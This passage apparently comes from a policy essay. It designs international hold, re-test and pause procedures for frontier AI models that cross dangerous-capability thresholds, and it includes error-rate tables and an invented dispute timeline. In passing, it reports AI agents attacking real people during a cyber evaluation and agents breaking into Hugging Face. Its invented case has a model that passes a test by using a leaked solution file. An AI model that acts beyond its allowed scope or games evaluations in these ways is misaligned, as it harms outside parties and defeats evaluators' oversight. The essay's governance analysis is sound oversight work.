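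The agreement can name the re-testers in advance or draw them by lot for each case. Naming them lets the institutes keep secure servers and cleared staff ready, while a lottery makes it harder to lobby them. Either way, the panel needs reserves, because an institute could be unable to run the tests for an entire 14-day hold. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. It reported the incident in August and could resume most of its testing only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

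Re-testers should replay the recorded attack and also set new tasks. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI feared that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 more recently published flaws. New tasks like these show whether the model can succeed without remembering the answer. The logs can be very long, so tools such as AISI's open-source Transect should save time by helping evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

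### Votes and defaults

The re-testers can decide alone, or every institute that has read the logs can vote on their report. Letting the re-testers decide is faster and leaves the decision with the people who did the work, but a wider vote makes it harder for one biased re-tester to determine the outcome. In either case, the institute that filed the finding and the home institute should not vote, since both have already taken a side.

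Two re-testers may also split. Suppose governments want the re-test as a whole to confirm 90% of correct findings and only 5% of mistaken ones. How good each re-tester must be depends on how many of them have to agree:

| A long pause follows if | Correct findings each must confirm | Mistaken findings each may confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Both re-testers confirm | 95% | 22% |
| Either re-tester confirms | 68% | 2.5% |
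| Two of three confirm, with the third called in after a split | 80% | 13.5% |

The last row is the most realistic, because an institute with the earlier illustrative rates (80% detection, 10% false alarms) would roughly meet it. The figures assume that the re-testers make independent errors, but the re-testers will all be reading the same logs, so they may well make the same mistake.

If the deadline passes and nobody has acted, the hold can lapse or continue. Letting it lapse protects the developer from an alarm that no one checks, but leaves the public exposed if institutes or governments stall. A lapse suits a model that the developer can still switch off later. A hold on open weights is better continued, because they can't be recalled once released. The agreement can also penalize inaction. Mengesha suggests bonds that companies and public bodies would forfeit if they failed to act once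 their own declared trigger was met. For a government institute, losing its place on the re-testing panel for a year may be a more practical penalty than losing money.

### Ending a long pause

A long pause can end on a fixed date unless a vote extends it, or it can end once the developer meets stated conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares such options for a much broader limit on AI development. A fixed date is easy to verify, and many treaties have used one. But developers can spend the last months preparing to speed up again, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Conditions follow the danger more closely, but companies will work hard to satisfy their wording even if that doesn't serve their purpose, and governments may disagree about whether the conditions have been met.

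Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, after which an organisation created at the start of the pause specifies the conditions for safe development. When the pause covers a single model, the conditions should be set within weeks, because the model may be obsolete in six months.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a pause can also end in stages. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It did not restart a large training run until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. A staged end lets harmless work resume sooner, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a single end date.

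A pause should not renew automatically. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. The same effect would help the rivals of a paused developer. If computing power doubled every year, a training run that took 100 days at the start of a 180-day pause would take 71 days at the end.

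A government could also try to free its developer from a pause by leaving the agreement. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, while the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. A government that gave four months' notice on the day a 180-day pause began would leave about two months before the pause ended. With 12 months' notice, the pause would end first. The simplest solution is to keep a pause binding if a government withdraws after it has started.

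### Protecting secrets

Re-testers can either examine dangerous logs and a developer's trade secrets at a secure site or receive copies. A secure site makes leaks less likely and easier to trace. With copies, re-testers can work faster and use their own tools.

Scher and colleagues prefer supervised access to training code and data, with a log of who looked at what, and forbid inspectors from taking data out of the facility. But their draft requires the agency to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which would discourage developers in other countries from being open with the agency.

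The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful compromise. The inspected state may shield confidential information unrelated to the convention. It may also refuse an observer from the country that accused it, but the final report must record the refusal. A developer could likewise black out secrets unrelated to the threshold, as long as the re-test report listed what the developer had withheld.

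### A disputed case from day 0

The following case is invented. Five institutes, A to E, belong to an agreement, and A is the developer's home institute. The model runs on the developer's servers and already has some customers. A wider launch is due on day 10. B finds that the model has crossed the cyber threshold, but A has tested it and disagrees. C and D will re-test it, with E in reserve.

| Day | What happens | Who could stall, and how | What limits the damage |
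|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's finding passes the credibility test, and a 14-day hold starts | B could leave out logs that weaken its case | No hold starts until the logs are complete |
| 2 | A files its objection with its own logs | The home government could classify A's logs | An objection without logs carries no weight |
| 3 | C and D receive the logs and the model | The developer could delay, or its government could forbid access | The 14 days stop running until access begins |
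| 7 | C and D confirm that they have started | Either could do nothing | E replaces an institute that hasn't started |
| 11 | C and D report | They could split | E breaks the tie by day 14 |
| 14 | The hold becomes a 180-day pause or lapses | The home government could refuse to enforce a pause | The other governments close their markets |

During the hold, the developer adds no customers and withdraws the model's exploit-building abilities from users it hasn't vetted. The launch has to wait.

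The rule that stops the clock on day 3 matters most. According to dates given by Kelly and The Straits Times, 17 days passed between the first report of the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI and the first report of its reversal. If the hold lapsed automatically, a request like that could outlast it.

Five institutes are also barely enough. With A and B excluded, E is the only reserve, so it can't both replace a re-tester and break a tie. A small group should therefore invite an outside institute to serve as a second reserve.

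With a 10% prior, the probability of a crossing is 16% after one positive and one negative finding, when C and D begin. A confirmation multiplies the odds by 18 (0.90/0.05), and a re-test that fails to confirm the crossing multiplies them by about 0.11 (0.10/0.95).

If C and D confirm the finding, the probability rises to 78%, and the pause is set to run from day 14 to day 194. Suppose the panel publishes its condition by day 30, requiring that unvetted users be unable to get working exploits out of the model. On day 80 the developer submits new safeguards. C and D spend three weeks attacking them without success, and vetted security companies get full access back on day 101. Everyone else regains access in stages, and the pause ends before day 194.

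Several parties could still cause delays. C and D could put off testing the safeguards, so they need a deadline for that too, with E taking over if they miss it. B's government might push to renew the pause to hold back a foreign rival, so a renewal should require new evidence and a vote without B. The developer could submit one weak fix after another, but if each new application had to show a real change, this would mainly waste the developer's own time.

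In the other branch, C and D replay the attack and discover that the model had found a solution file left in the test environment. The model fails their new tasks. The probability of a crossing drops to 2.0%, the hold lapses on day 14, and the model launches four days late. B could file again over a slightly different version of the model or wording of the threshold, but a filing without new evidence should fail the credibility test. B's government can still close its own market to the model.

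Even at a probability of 2.0%, continuing the pause would be worthwhile if a missed crossing were more than 48 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio that high is unlikely for most cyber thresholds but plausible for a biological one, so one failed re-test should not be enough to end a pause over a biological finding.

### What the second stage gains and costs

The re-test's value across many models is easy to calculate from the earlier figures for one positive finding out of five (99.97% detection, 41.0% false alarms). If the re-test confirms 90% of true positives and 5% of false ones, then:

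- final detection = 0.9997 × 0.90 = 90.0%
- harmless models that get a long pause = 0.4095 × 0.05 = 2.0%
- average loss for a harmless model = 0.4095 × (14 + 0.05 × 180) = 9.4 days

| Rule | Dangerous models that get a 180-day pause | Harmless models that get one | Average days a harmless model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding alone imposes 180 days | 99.97% | 41.0% | 73.7 |
| 14-day hold, then re-test | 90.0% | 2.0% | 9.4 |
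| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.9% | 1.5 |

The three-of-five rule does better than the two-stage procedure on all three measures. It catches more of the dangerous models, gives fewer harmless ones a long pause and delays harmless models for less time. These figures exclude any time a model spends waiting for the vote. The two-stage procedure is much better than letting one finding impose a 180-day pause, but that rule is easy to improve on.

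The early hold may still be a reason to choose it. Under three-of-five, a dangerous model already in use keeps running until a third institute reports a crossing. For an unreleased model, the hold adds nothing if the developer has to wait for the vote anyway.

The other reason is that institutes may be few, biased or unequal. The next table keeps the re-test rates at 90% and 5%, which assumes that even a weak institute can check an attack that another has recorded. Each cell shows the share of dangerous models that get a long pause, then the share of harmless models that do.

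| Situation | Hold, then re-test | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three institutes | 89.3% / 1.4% | 89.6% / 2.8% |
| Only two institutes have the model, and others re-test from logs | 86.4% / 1.0% | 64.0% / 1.0% |
| One of five never reports a crossing | 89.9% / 1.7% | 81.9% / 0.4% |
| One strong institute (95% / 5%), four weak ones (60% / 20%) | 89.9% / 3.1% | 80.4% / 3.5% |
| All five detect only 40% of crossings | 83.0% / 2.0% | 31.7% / 0.9% |

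The procedure helps most when institutes overlook crossings or hide them, because one good finding is enough to start a re-test. It is much less useful against an institute that always reports a crossing, because every harmless model would then face the 14-day hold and lose 23 days on average, compared with 9.4 under three-of-five.

Harmless models lose more time to the short holds (5.7 days on average) than to mistaken long pauses (3.7 days), so a stricter credibility test at the start would save more time than a better re-test.

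### Judging a proposed rule

Someone who has to judge a draft can put these questions to it:

1. Which activities must stop, and can the developer stop them without shutting down everything else?
2. Can an institute in another country check the evidence, even if it doesn't have the model?
3. At each deadline, what happens if the developer, an institute or a government does nothing?
4. Can one government start, prevent, extend or end a pause by itself, and for how long?
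5. How many institutes will really get access, and what are the rule's error rates with that number?
6. Who steps in if a re-tester is out of action or has an interest in the result?
7. How many days does a harmless model lose on average, and what share of dangerous models go ahead?
8. What must a developer show to end a pause, and how soon will it know?
9. Does a pause continue if the home government leaves the agreement?
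10. Does the final report list the evidence that anyone withheld?

Governments can answer some of these questions by running a drill on an old open-weight model. The drill would soon show, for example, whether two institutes can open each other's logs.

Repeated unconfirmed triggers are the most visible sign of trouble once the rule is in force, and Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. But even a healthy procedure produces many unconfirmed triggers. At the illustrative rates and a 10% prior, 77% of holds would lapse even if everybody were honest. Five lapses in a row would happen by chance 27% of the time, ten in a row 7% and twenty 0.5%. With only a few cases a year, it is better to ask why each hold lapsed than to count the lapses. If one institute's recorded attacks keep failing in replay, it is testing badly or dishonestly. If holds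 lapse because nobody finished the re-test, the fault lies with the panel or with whoever withheld the model.

If every hold is confirmed, that is also a warning sign. The re-testers may be approving whatever they receive, or institutes may be filing only when the case is beyond doubt and the danger has existed for some time.

Shrinking access can be harder to notice, because when fewer institutes test a model, they will usually raise fewer alarms. The secretariat should publish how many institutes received each model, how many days they had before release and whether the filters were off. If access falls by any of these measures soon after a positive finding, the developer or its government should explain why, even if every hold so far has ended on time.
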